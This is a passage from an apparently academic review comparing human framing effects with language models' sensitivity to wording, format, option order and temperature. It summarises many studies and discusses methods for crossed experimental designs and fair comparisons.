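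The scoring confirms this reading. If a model picks option A in a share *p*(gain) of runs with gains and *p*(loss) of runs with losses, its "frame consistency" is

$$1 - \text{average of } \left|\,p(\text{gain}) - \bigl(1 - p(\text{loss})\bigr)\right|$$

A model gets a perfect score of 1 only if it picks A for losses exactly as often as it picks B for gains. Someone who always goes by average payoffs does this, but so do some very different choosers. Several hypothetical choosers would get these scores on the second pair, with A listed first.

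| Chooser | Picks A for gains | Picks A for losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by average payoffs | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Avoids risk for gains, seeks it for losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always takes the first option listed | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A model therefore scores lower if it makes the *same* choice when gains turn into losses. A conversational model could get a low score by ignoring the word "lose" or by favoring the first option, and Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options strongly influenced these models. People scored higher than conversational models, which surprised them. But people's choices were much closer to an even split, especially for losses, and that alone raises the score, as the coin-tosser example shows.

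The experiment does show that reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as they would if they always picked the option with the highest average payoff. The correlation between actual choices and the choices this rule would make was at least 0.86 for reasoning models from major providers, less than 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to matter, because the mathematical version of a small Qwen model chose in this way and the ordinary version did not.

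A model that calculates averages should also choose the same option under either wording when one option has a better average, provided that it gets the same numbers from both descriptions. In the disease problem, however, the averages are equal, so the calculation doesn't favor either program and the wording could still determine the choice. The experiment therefore doesn't support arguments that depend on reasoning models ignoring gain-loss wording, such as the earlier ones about "at least 200" and about gist.

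*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts in four model families, including Qwen, and varied the limit on thinking from 0 to 8,192 tokens. The models worked through 30 short problems covering six biases, including framing. The reasoning models did not show smaller biases than their counterparts in any family, and longer thinking did not reliably reduce the biases. But anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the direction usual for people, so there was no human-like framing effect for reasoning to remove. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) also found a framing effect close to zero for gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, when the prompt did not name the experiment or assign a persona.

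Some reasoning models show little or no human-like framing effect when choosing between options, while the advice from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly changes with the wording. The difference could come from the models or from the task. One way to find out would be to test a single model on the same choices and requests for advice, with thinking on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash would be a convenient model to start with, since its 27-point gap was measured with thinking off.

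### Steady choices, shifting probabilities

A model can also make nearly the same choices under both wordings even though the probabilities it assigns change a great deal. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested TypeSafe AI's model Jev 1.13.0 between 30 September and 5 October 2026. Jev assigns a probability to each option and selects the most probable one, rather than writing text.

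On the disease problem, Jev selected the sure option in all 500 runs with gain wording and in 485 of 500 with loss wording, a gap of 3 points. But loss wording raised the average probability of the gamble by 34 points. Judging by Jev's confidence scores, the probability of the sure option fell from about 95% to about 60%, so it usually remained the more probable option. A chatbot with the same probabilities would show a framing gap of 34 points when sampled at a temperature of 1, and almost no gap at a temperature near zero.

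In an edited version of the problem, Jev selected the sure option every time, and loss wording *lowered* the probability of the gamble by 11 points. A general tendency to take risks to avoid losses can't explain both results. Familiarity may have affected Jev's answers to the original problem. Imperatrice and colleagues also gave Jev a well-known probability puzzle, which it answered correctly in all 500 runs, and an edited version, which it got wrong in all 500.

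### Yes and no in moral questions

Rewording can also reverse what "yes" means. Someone with a firm view of an act should answer "yes" to either "Do you approve of this?" or "Do you oppose this?" and "no" to the other, though someone undecided could reasonably answer "no" to both. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared the advice of people and models on moral dilemmas. Unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so their advice depended on the phrasing. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the same difference between people and models appeared with everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned towards "no" whether it meant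 agreeing or disagreeing.

A model's answer of "no" might reflect a preference for the word, its place in the list of answers or the verdict it expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these with 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each of the 20 dilemmas offered two courses of action, such as breaking a moral rule for the greater good or keeping it. Huang measured how often a model endorsed the first course when doing so meant answering "yes", then subtracted how often it endorsed that course when doing so meant answering "no". A model with no bias scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

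Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first, and Huang's figures imply a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two scores, −0.70, measures the model's bias toward the word "no". Half the difference between the two scores, −0.21, measures its bias toward the second option. The model's apparent tendency to reject things was therefore largely a preference for the word "no" and for the option listed second.

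GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse problem. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored only −0.08 and seemed almost unbiased. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and balanced their order, the model favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42. It tended to say it approved when asked whether it approved, and that it opposed when asked whether it opposed. A bias towards the word "no" had presumably hidden this tendency in the ordinary yes-no questions.

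Reasoning reduced some of these biases but did not reliably remove them. Sonnet 4.5's score moved from −0.91 to about −0.21, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest effort Huang tested. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases with maximum reasoning but several clear ones with thinking off. Newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of calls, so a study that compares reasoning settings may not be comparing different amounts of reasoning.

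The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and they disappeared where it had a strong view. Huang measured the strength of these views by separately having the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, with varied wording. A model's position on a dilemma, measured from −1 to 1, typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the rating question. Huang also had models state a decision in their own words and used a second model to classify it. These decisions agreed well with the ratings (the typical correlation was 0.87).

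A model's yes-no answers could be badly inconsistent even when it had a fairly steady position that other methods could detect. But Huang never changed the dilemmas. The ratings and free answers are evidence that a model's position can stay the same when the question format changes, which is called procedure invariance. They don't show that it would stay the same if the description of the act changed.

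## Sensitivity of language models to format, option order and paraphrase

Some of the models Huang tested changed their answers when A and B replaced "yes" and "no", although the dilemmas stayed the same. This is an example of prompt sensitivity, in which a model's answers vary because of changes in wording, order or format that don't change the task.

Gain and loss wording carries meaning because it emphasizes either survivors or deaths. A neutral paraphrase is supposed to preserve both meaning and emphasis, as when "Is the following statement accurate?" replaces "Is this statement factually correct?" Other changes affect only surface features, such as a colon, a line break, the letters that label the options or their order.

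People respond to changes of emphasis, as the disease problem shows, and to at least one surface feature, option order. Survey respondents favor options in certain positions, more often the last than the first, although *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes these effects as generally modest. But nobody would expect a missing colon to change a person's opinion, and the letters that label the options should hardly matter either. Neutral paraphrases are harder to classify, because a reader could take "factually correct" to set a stricter standard than "accurate".

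### Measuring the effect of format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, made the best-known measurements. They treated a format as a set of choices about capital letters, spaces, the numbering of options and the separators after field names such as "Passage" and "Answer". They sampled equivalent formats, tested a model on the same task in each, and reported the spread:

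$$\text{spread} = \text{highest accuracy} - \text{lowest accuracy}$$

If four formats give accuracies of 55%, 62%, 70% and 71%, the spread is 16 points.

The models were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to sort passages by whether they involved stereotypes about gender, profession, race or religion. It got 4.3% right when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Guessing would get about 25% right if the four categories were equally common, so the colons may have led the model to give one rare label to nearly every passage.

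The paper's main figure is a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. A wider search through 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B on one task and 56.2 for GPT-3.5 on another, though the median spreads were only 17.1 and 6.4. Because the spread depends only on the best and worst formats, it can only grow as researchers try more of them. It shows how much an unlucky choice of format can lower a score, but not how much a typical change of format affects it.

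### A flaw in the models or in the scoring

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by which valid answer they assigned the highest probability, regardless of what they would have written. They also tried a second method, which required the model's text to begin with the expected answer. Changing a single formatting feature, such as one space, moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when answers were scored by probability and in 24% when they were scored by the text. Some of the measured sensitivity therefore depended on the scoring method.

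Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in language models comes from how their answers are scored. Suppose a prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B". The model's next word should be "I", so the probabilities it gives to the bare letters at that point may be a poor guide to which option it would pick. A program that matches words will also mark down "Fifty years" if the answer key has "50 years".

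To test this, they gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual rules where such rules existed, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each written answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the usual rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under those rules and half a point when Gemini did the scoring. Rankings of the four open models were also much more consistent across templates with Gemini's scoring, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

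Changing the scoring made little difference on mathematics problems, where the usual rules already recognize equivalent expressions. But it reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14 points to 2. So some of the spread that Sclar and colleagues found in similar models was probably also an artifact, though the tasks and formats were different.

However, answers to individual questions can change even when average accuracy is stable. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark, and all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong for only 73% of questions. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, this was true of 86%, so the answers to seven of the 50 questions switched between right and wrong depending on the template, though overall accuracy barely changed. Gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others, just as switches in opposite directions can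 cancel out in a framing gap.

Requiring agreement across all 12 templates is also a demanding test. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing whether an answer was right, about 27% of questions would show at least one change. Hua and colleagues' evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than their title suggests, namely that rewording a prompt rarely changes how good a model looks overall but does change some individual answers.

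Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reply to them directly in *JudgeSense*, pointing out that if a language model does the scoring, someone should check whether its verdicts depend on the wording of its own instructions. They tested 25 models as judges on 880 items. They gave each judge one instruction twice and a reworded instruction twice, so that they would not mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of wording. The judges had to answer with short fixed labels, such as "yes" and "no", which leaves little room for the scoring errors that Hua and colleagues describe.

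Claude Haiku gave summaries the same rating for coherence 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 79.2% when it was reworded, a drop of about 21 points. Across judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points on coherence, 6 on whether a statement was true, and 3 to 5 on two tasks that compared texts. After the researchers allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the drops for coherence and truth clearly exceeded the 2-point threshold they had set.

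This doesn't overturn Hua and colleagues' scores, because their judge only had to compare an answer with the correct one, which is easier than rating coherence from 1 to 5, and its verdicts largely matched the human annotators'. The result on true statements matters more for the question of belief, because asking a model whether a statement is true is the most direct way to find out whether it believes it. A near-synonymous question changed the answer in about one case in 18, on top of the changes expected from repeating the same question.

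The paper also shows how easily an experimenter can create false inconsistencies. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version, partly because one of its supposedly equivalent instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that followed the instructions perfectly would therefore have seemed to contradict itself.

### How newer models compare

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks. Padding means adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

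| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These losses are far smaller than the extremes that Sclar and colleagues reported, but they have not disappeared. Paraphrase did little harm to any model except GPT-5. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier to read by using more standard wording. The word-level changes harmed every model more than paraphrase did. These larger losses are weak evidence that models differ from people, who can also misread a sentence with missing words and typos.

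Romanou and colleagues estimate that changes in the prompt account for roughly half the variance in whether answers were correct for most open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These shares are upper limits, since each model answered each version only once and some answers might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss under three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

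Other tests of recent models gave conflicting results. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading reasoning models correctly answered 97% to 99% of questions from the American law school admission test, whether the prompt had no added instruction, an expert persona or a strict answer format. But when a model is nearly always right, there are few answers for a change of format to affect. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in one legal task when the prompt included worked examples, and to 45.5% under a simpler prompt without them. About half the correct answers were "yes". Removing the examples changed the prompt's content as well as its format, but the model could evidently do the task much better than its answers to the longer prompt suggested.

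### One case, dozens of questions

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of nine open models by asking about the same legal, financial and medical cases in many wordings. In one case, someone wants to bring a small claims action against a national chain, and the right category is "courts". The questions include "Is this a courts question?", "This is not a courts question, correct?" and "Is this a consumer question?" Some versions add a premise that favors one answer.

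Mean accuracy counts every question separately. Strict accuracy counts a case only if the model answers every version of its question correctly.

| | Yes-no questions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of versions per case | 63 | 33 |
| Mean accuracy, lowest to highest model | 52–61% | 48–60% |
| Strict accuracy, lowest to highest model | 0% | 1–35% |

The zero is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. They got only slightly more than half the yes-no questions right, and a model that always answered "yes" would get half right and no case completely right. Even a model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would get all 63 versions of a case right only about 4% of the time. "No" is also an ambiguous reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?", since it could mean "No, it isn't."

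The multiple-choice results are more informative. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered every version correctly in 35% of cases, which would be practically impossible if its errors were spread evenly across cases. It was therefore reliable on some cases, while its answers on others changed easily between versions. Much of this variation followed hints in the question. The models' accuracy was 55% to 62% with a neutral question, 70% to 90% when the question favored the right option and 48% to 62% when it favored a wrong one.

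*Framing QA* is therefore mostly evidence about leading questions, which carry meaning, and is weaker evidence about neutral paraphrase. It also covers only open models that answered directly, in at most 16 tokens. It is not known whether reasoning models or the leading commercial models would do better.

### Survey answers from people and models

Survey researchers have long studied how the form of a question affects people's answers, so surveys allow a more direct comparison between models and people. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from a large American census survey. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A". When the researchers randomized the order of the answers to remove this bias, the models' choices were close to random. The models then seemed to resemble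 whichever groups of people had the most evenly spread answers, but this resemblance is not evidence of the models' opinions.

Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested whether models share human response biases by comparing their answers to 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. Some alterations were of kinds that shift people's answers, and others were not. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the nine models generally did not show the human pattern. Training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the alterations that affect people and more sensitive to the ones that don't.

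In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) found that every model they tested favored the last option, as people often do. But the size of such order effects can be quite different from that in people. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the order of the answers moved a small Microsoft model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale.

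Models also have more trouble than people with statements that have opposite meanings. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy new ideas" should disagree with "I usually resist new ideas". In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), every model distinguished such statements less sharply than people did. People's average agreement score for the second statement was 1.86, while one model's score was 3.86.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared opinion questions with questions that have a correct answer. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0. The table gives the average share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer to a question, so 100% means the answer never changed.

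| Change | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 94% | 93% |
| Paraphrase | 94% | 89% |
| Option labels | 83% | 77% |
| Separators, spacing and layout | 87% | 74% |
| Option order | 49% | 33% |

The figures for option order may be unreliable. Kamal and colleagues explain how they translated new labels back into the old ones, but not whether they did the same after shuffling the options. If they compared only letters, a model that chose the same opinion in its new position would have counted as inconsistent, which could explain why the figures are so low. The other rows don't have this problem, and they show that new labels and layouts changed answers more often than new wording did.

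Together, these studies suggest that people's answers change mainly when the emphasis or meaning changes, while models' answers may also change when neither does. The evidence for this contrast is strong for small open models answering directly. It is weaker for the leading models, since padding lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by less than 2 points. But several recent Claude and GPT models still favored particular words or positions in Huang's moral dilemmas.

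The contrast also depends on the question. The biases Huang found disappeared where a model had a strong view, and Kamal and colleagues found that layout mattered less when the question had a correct answer. A model whose answer changes with the layout may therefore have no settled answer to that question but stable answers to many others. Irrelevant features, such as which option they heard last, can also sway undecided people, though punctuation probably doesn't.

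## How to compare human framing effects with prompt sensitivity

The contrast between people and models comes mostly from separate experiments that used different questions, instructions and scoring. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same reworded instructions to people recruited online and to five open models. Both groups judged how offensive some texts were and which emotions other texts expressed. Both gave different answers when the set of labels changed, but typos and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models.

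This is better evidence than two separate experiments, though the comparison is still not quite even. Cost limited the human test to ten versions of each instruction, and Li and colleagues picked six of them by how much they had changed the models' answers, from most to least. A version picked because models reacted strongly to it may make models look more sensitive than they usually are. Ten people answered each question, while each model was run 100 times. Small groups tend to exaggerate shifts, so the smaller human sample can't explain why people seemed steadier.

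### The same questions and instructions

People and models need the same questions and instructions. If people answer the disease problem and a model advises on a friend's startup, a difference could come from either the respondents or the questions. Ge and colleagues gave people and models the same gambles, but asked models for some kinds of explanation that they did not ask people for, so some of their results have no human counterpart.

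Option order can hide a framing effect or create the appearance of one. Suppose a model strongly favors whichever option comes first. If the sure option always comes first, the model will choose it nearly every time under both wordings, which hides any effect of the frame. If the sure option comes first only in the gain version, the model will choose it more often in that version even if the wording has no effect. Researchers can prevent both problems by balancing the order within each frame, for people as well as models.

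They also need a rule for what counts as a neutral paraphrase. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to have the same task, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By that standard, replacing "yes" and "no" with A and B changes the format, and its effect must be measured separately.

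A respondent who pays no attention to wording will have a framing gap of zero. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people rated a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners as much less moral than one to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, largely rated the two as equally moral. Newer models may well rate them differently, but a comparison should still include some pairs like this, where a small change of wording changes the meaning and should change the answer.

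### What a percentage counts

When 60% of a group take the sure option, 60% of them might always take it, or each person might take it 60% of the time. When a single model takes the sure option in 60% of its answers, the split can't come from differences between people.

To get a similar figure for people, researchers must ask each person many times. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, analysed data from 43 students who each faced 384 versions of the disease problem, with varying diseases, numbers and probabilities. The students gambled 40% of the time under gain wording and 60% under loss wording. But they differed greatly in their general taste for gambling. Where a typical student would gamble half the time, the fitted models imply that a student one standard deviation above average would gamble about 73% of the time,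 and one equally far below average about 27%. (The students had at most three seconds for each choice, so their rates may not match those of people who can take their time.)

A model's percentages also depend on temperature, which has no human equivalent. Suppose a model answers with a single letter and gives the sure option a probability of 0.70 under gain wording and 0.45 under loss wording. The table gives the results at other temperatures.

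| Temperature | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 47% | 13 points |
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 84% | 40% | 44 points |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The gap grows here because the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half. With Jev, both were above one half, so the gap would shrink. Ge and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and Li and colleagues used 0.6, so even the same model could have shown different gaps in their two experiments. Averaging over more runs can't remove the effect of temperature, so researchers need to repeat the test at several temperatures and report how the gap changes, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends for any choice that a study holds fixed.

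Treating repeated runs of a model as if they were different people can even reverse a result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose presents PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models, including one on false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose had a model state a preference and estimate how many others would agree, then compared the estimates with the model's other runs. The estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 points too low, the opposite of false consensus. Bose attributes this to the runs mostly agreeing with one another, and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside group instead.

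### Separating the frame from the paraphrase

In this invented example, a group of people and a model each have a framing gap of 25 points. Neutral paraphrases change the share of sure choices within each frame by up to 5 points for the people and up to 30 points for the model.

If the experimenter had used only one wording per frame, the human and model gaps would look alike. The model's 30-point spread could produce its gap, while the 5-point spread in humans is too small to produce theirs. Suppose the frame had no effect on the model, and the details of each prompt put the model's rate at one of four equally likely levels, 10 points apart. Two independently written prompts, one for each frame, would then show a 30-point gap in the expected direction one time in 16.

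To separate the two influences, the experimenter can write several versions of the parts that both frames share, such as the story and the final question, and pair each version with both the gain and the loss wording. The table, which includes two possible models, gives the percentage choosing the sure option under gain wording, then under loss wording, with the gap in brackets.

| Paraphrase | People | Model A | Model B |
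|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 / 46 (24) | 85 / 60 (25) | 85 / 30 (55) |
| 2 | 73 / 48 (25) | 55 / 30 (25) | 55 / 60 (−5) |
| 3 | 68 / 43 (25) | 75 / 50 (25) | 75 / 40 (35) |
| 4 | 71 / 45 (26) | 65 / 40 (25) | 65 / 50 (15) |
| Average | 70.5 / 45.5 (25) | 70 / 45 (25) | 70 / 45 (25) |

Each percentage is a sum of four parts:

$$s_{fp} = m + F_f + P_p + I_{fp}$$

Here *m* is the overall average, *F* is the effect of the frame, *P* is the effect of the paraphrase, and *I* is their interaction, meaning how much the frame's effect depends on the paraphrase. In all three columns, *F* adds 12.5 points for gain wording and subtracts 12.5 for loss wording. For Model A, *P* reaches 15 points and *I* is zero, so its answers vary a lot with the prompt but also show a clear framing effect. For Model B, *P* is zero and *I* reaches 15 points, so the paraphrase determines the size and even the direction of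 the gap between gain and loss wording.

A framing effect can therefore exist despite a large spread across paraphrases, but the experimenter needs the crossed design to find it. If the four paraphrases are a random sample of all the ways to write the problem, the 95% confidence interval for Model B's average gap runs from about −16 to 66 points. That interval includes zero, so four paraphrases aren't enough to show that Model B has a framing effect. Running each prompt a thousand more times wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of paraphrases.

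Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating a sample of test materials as if it were the whole set of interest. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds a similar error in studies that take one output per prompt and so mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt. Taking a few outputs per prompt is not much safer because, as *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out, differences between prompt averages always include some sampling noise. If a model's true rate were 50% for all four paraphrases, 30 runs of each would still show a spread of about 19 points on average, and 1,000 runs of each would show about 3 points. Human studies have the same problem, and adding participants costs more than adding model runs. With 400 people in each of the eight cells, chance alone would produce a spread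 of about 5 points.

*The Unsampled Truth* (2026) summarizes this kind of variation in one figure for models that answer personality questionnaires while playing a persona. The figure is the variation explained by four prompt features that should be irrelevant, divided by the variation explained by those features and the persona together. A similar share for the invented example, counting everything except the frame as irrelevant, is 2% for the people and 44% for each model. Because this share is the same for Models A and B, researchers should also report the gap for each paraphrase.

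Real human data look more like the first column, since the framing effect held up across most of the variations in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*. The evidence for models is more limited. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased only their original scenarios, not the mirrored ones, so their data can't fully separate the effect of the frame from the effect of the paraphrase.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that behavior alone can't show whether a bias comes from something stable inside a model or from surface sensitivity to prompts. A crossed experiment can partly separate the two, since a gap that survives many paraphrases is not a surface effect of any one of them. Huang and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, which could tell with 97.8% accuracy whether a prompt had encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut.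 The two kinds of prompt gave opposite advice, though, and the classifiers may only have detected that. As stronger evidence, the researchers cut biased answers by 26 to 32% by altering the activity along the directions they found. They did not test gain-loss wording, but their method could show whether a frame has the same internal effect under every paraphrase.

### When the experiment is in the training data

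Models learn from descriptions of the disease problem, which usually include the result. A model that chooses the gamble more often when the outcomes are worded as losses might therefore be responding to the wording or repeating the answer it learned from those descriptions. Ge and colleagues made learned answers less likely by writing gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them. PsyAgentBench tests directly for learned answers.

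Bose ran each experiment both with its name in the prompt and with the name hidden to make the task look routine. Each experiment also had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. In the framing experiment, fictional logistics failures replaced the disease. The prompt either gave the model no persona or added one sentence describing it as agreeable (warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony) or disagreeable (skeptical, independent and comfortable with disagreement). The released data contain 41,904 trials, all at a temperature of 0.7.

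The table gives the framing gaps in percentage points for gpt-oss-120B, the only model in this part of the study. Each gap is based on about 160 answers per frame.

| Content | Experiment's name | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Hidden | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Textbook | Given | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Invented | Hidden | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Invented | Given | 79 | 54 | −46 |

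Without a persona, the model showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment, when it showed a larger effect than the students did in 1981. The effect was stronger for the invented story (79) than for the textbook one (62), which is the opposite of what should happen if the model had simply recalled the published percentages. The model may have learned that framing experiments produce a shift between gains and losses, and reproduced that pattern. However, each kind of content came from a single scenario, so the difference may have more to do with those two stories than with familiarity.

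The near-zero gaps also need careful interpretation, because with the name hidden and no persona, the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings, which left little room for a gap. The disagreeable persona provides a partial check, since it reduced the sure choices to about half. The gap for the textbook story was still only 4 points, so lack of room was probably not the only reason for the missing effect there.

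A one-sentence persona also reversed the effect when the prompt named the experiment. A model described as comfortable with disagreement may have done the opposite of what the experiment was supposed to show. Bose warns that the sentence may act as an instruction rather than give the model a personality trait. Experiments with personas like this measure little besides the persona. In another one, on returning favors, the agreeable persona always agreed to a burdensome request and the disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not the other party had first done the model a favor.

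Anchoring followed a different pattern. Bose used an index that is 0 when estimates ignore the anchor and 1 when they move as far as the anchor does; for people it is about 0.49. For facts the model knew, the median index was exactly 0 under every persona, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. For invented quantities it ranged from 0.90 to 1.01. These high values may reflect reasonable reliance on the anchor rather than extreme bias, since the model had no other information about quantities that didn't exist. A fairer comparison with people would use quantities the model knows a little about.

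The clearest sign of memorized behavior came from the conformity experiment, in which several scripted participants give the same obviously wrong answer before the model answers. Bose tested three models, and all three almost never conformed when the experiment's name was hidden and they had no persona. With the name given and an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of trials on the textbook task but only 4% on the invented one. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 97% and 86%, so its behavior carried over to new material much better.

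Missing answers can also distort a comparison. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups, it refused in up to 24% of trials without a persona and in fewer than 5% with one. Refusals therefore filtered the two sets of answers differently. Bose's program at first recorded the refusals as unreadable answers because it did not recognize their curly apostrophes.

All of these results except those on conformity come from one model, and other models may behave differently. The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested had large framing gaps even though the prompt never mentioned framing. Bose has not yet tried giving the model the wrong name for a task, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring study. If the model then behaved as people do in anchoring studies, its behavior would depend on the label and not on recognizing the task.

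The hidden condition is the natural one for comparisons with people, since experimenters don't normally tell participants that they are in a framing study. Even with the name hidden, a model can still recognize a famous story, as can some people. Unfamiliar scenarios reduce the problem for both.

### Equal conditions and fair conditions

Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies also know something about gravity even though they clumsily drop their toys, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

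The same can happen when researchers compare people with models. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a case examined by Andrew Lampinen. An earlier study found that people were better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

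The argument for equal conditions is strong, and it applies to framing. If people can practice the task, ask what a word means or look back at the options, a model that must answer at once with a single letter faces a different test. Firestone suggests either giving machines human limits or giving people machine limits. An example of the second involves image-recognition programs that give patterns of visual noise odd-seeming labels, such as crossword puzzle or bagel. These programs have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people had to pick from the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

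Firestone's third suggestion is to give each system a different task when the same one would be unfair. Psychologists who study rewards use stickers for children and money for adults, because a dollar means little to a small child. In one comparison of vision, people and machines had to recognize objects from small patches of pictures. As the patches shrank, people's accuracy dropped sharply at a certain point, while machines' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit machines, the machines' accuracy dropped sharply too.

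The same test conditions can be harder for a model than for a person. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. People can look back at the alphabet and step along it, while a model without tools may fail because it counts positions badly, even if it can reason by analogy. Asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, because the question also requires an explicit judgment. In a framing experiment, answering with a single letter may be easy for people, who can think before they write it. A model that answers directly can't do this, so a fair test might let it write out its reasoning first.

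However, allowances of this kind could excuse any result. Someone could blame each of a model's inconsistent answers on an unsuitable format, or people's framing effects on fatigue or haste. Such explanations should be tested. If the format caused the inconsistency, the inconsistency should shrink when the format changes and return when the format changes back. Hua and colleagues' experiments on scoring showed the first of these effects, since much of the variation in accuracy disappeared once the scoring no longer depended on exact wording. A difference that remains after several reasonable adjustments is better evidence of a difference in competence.

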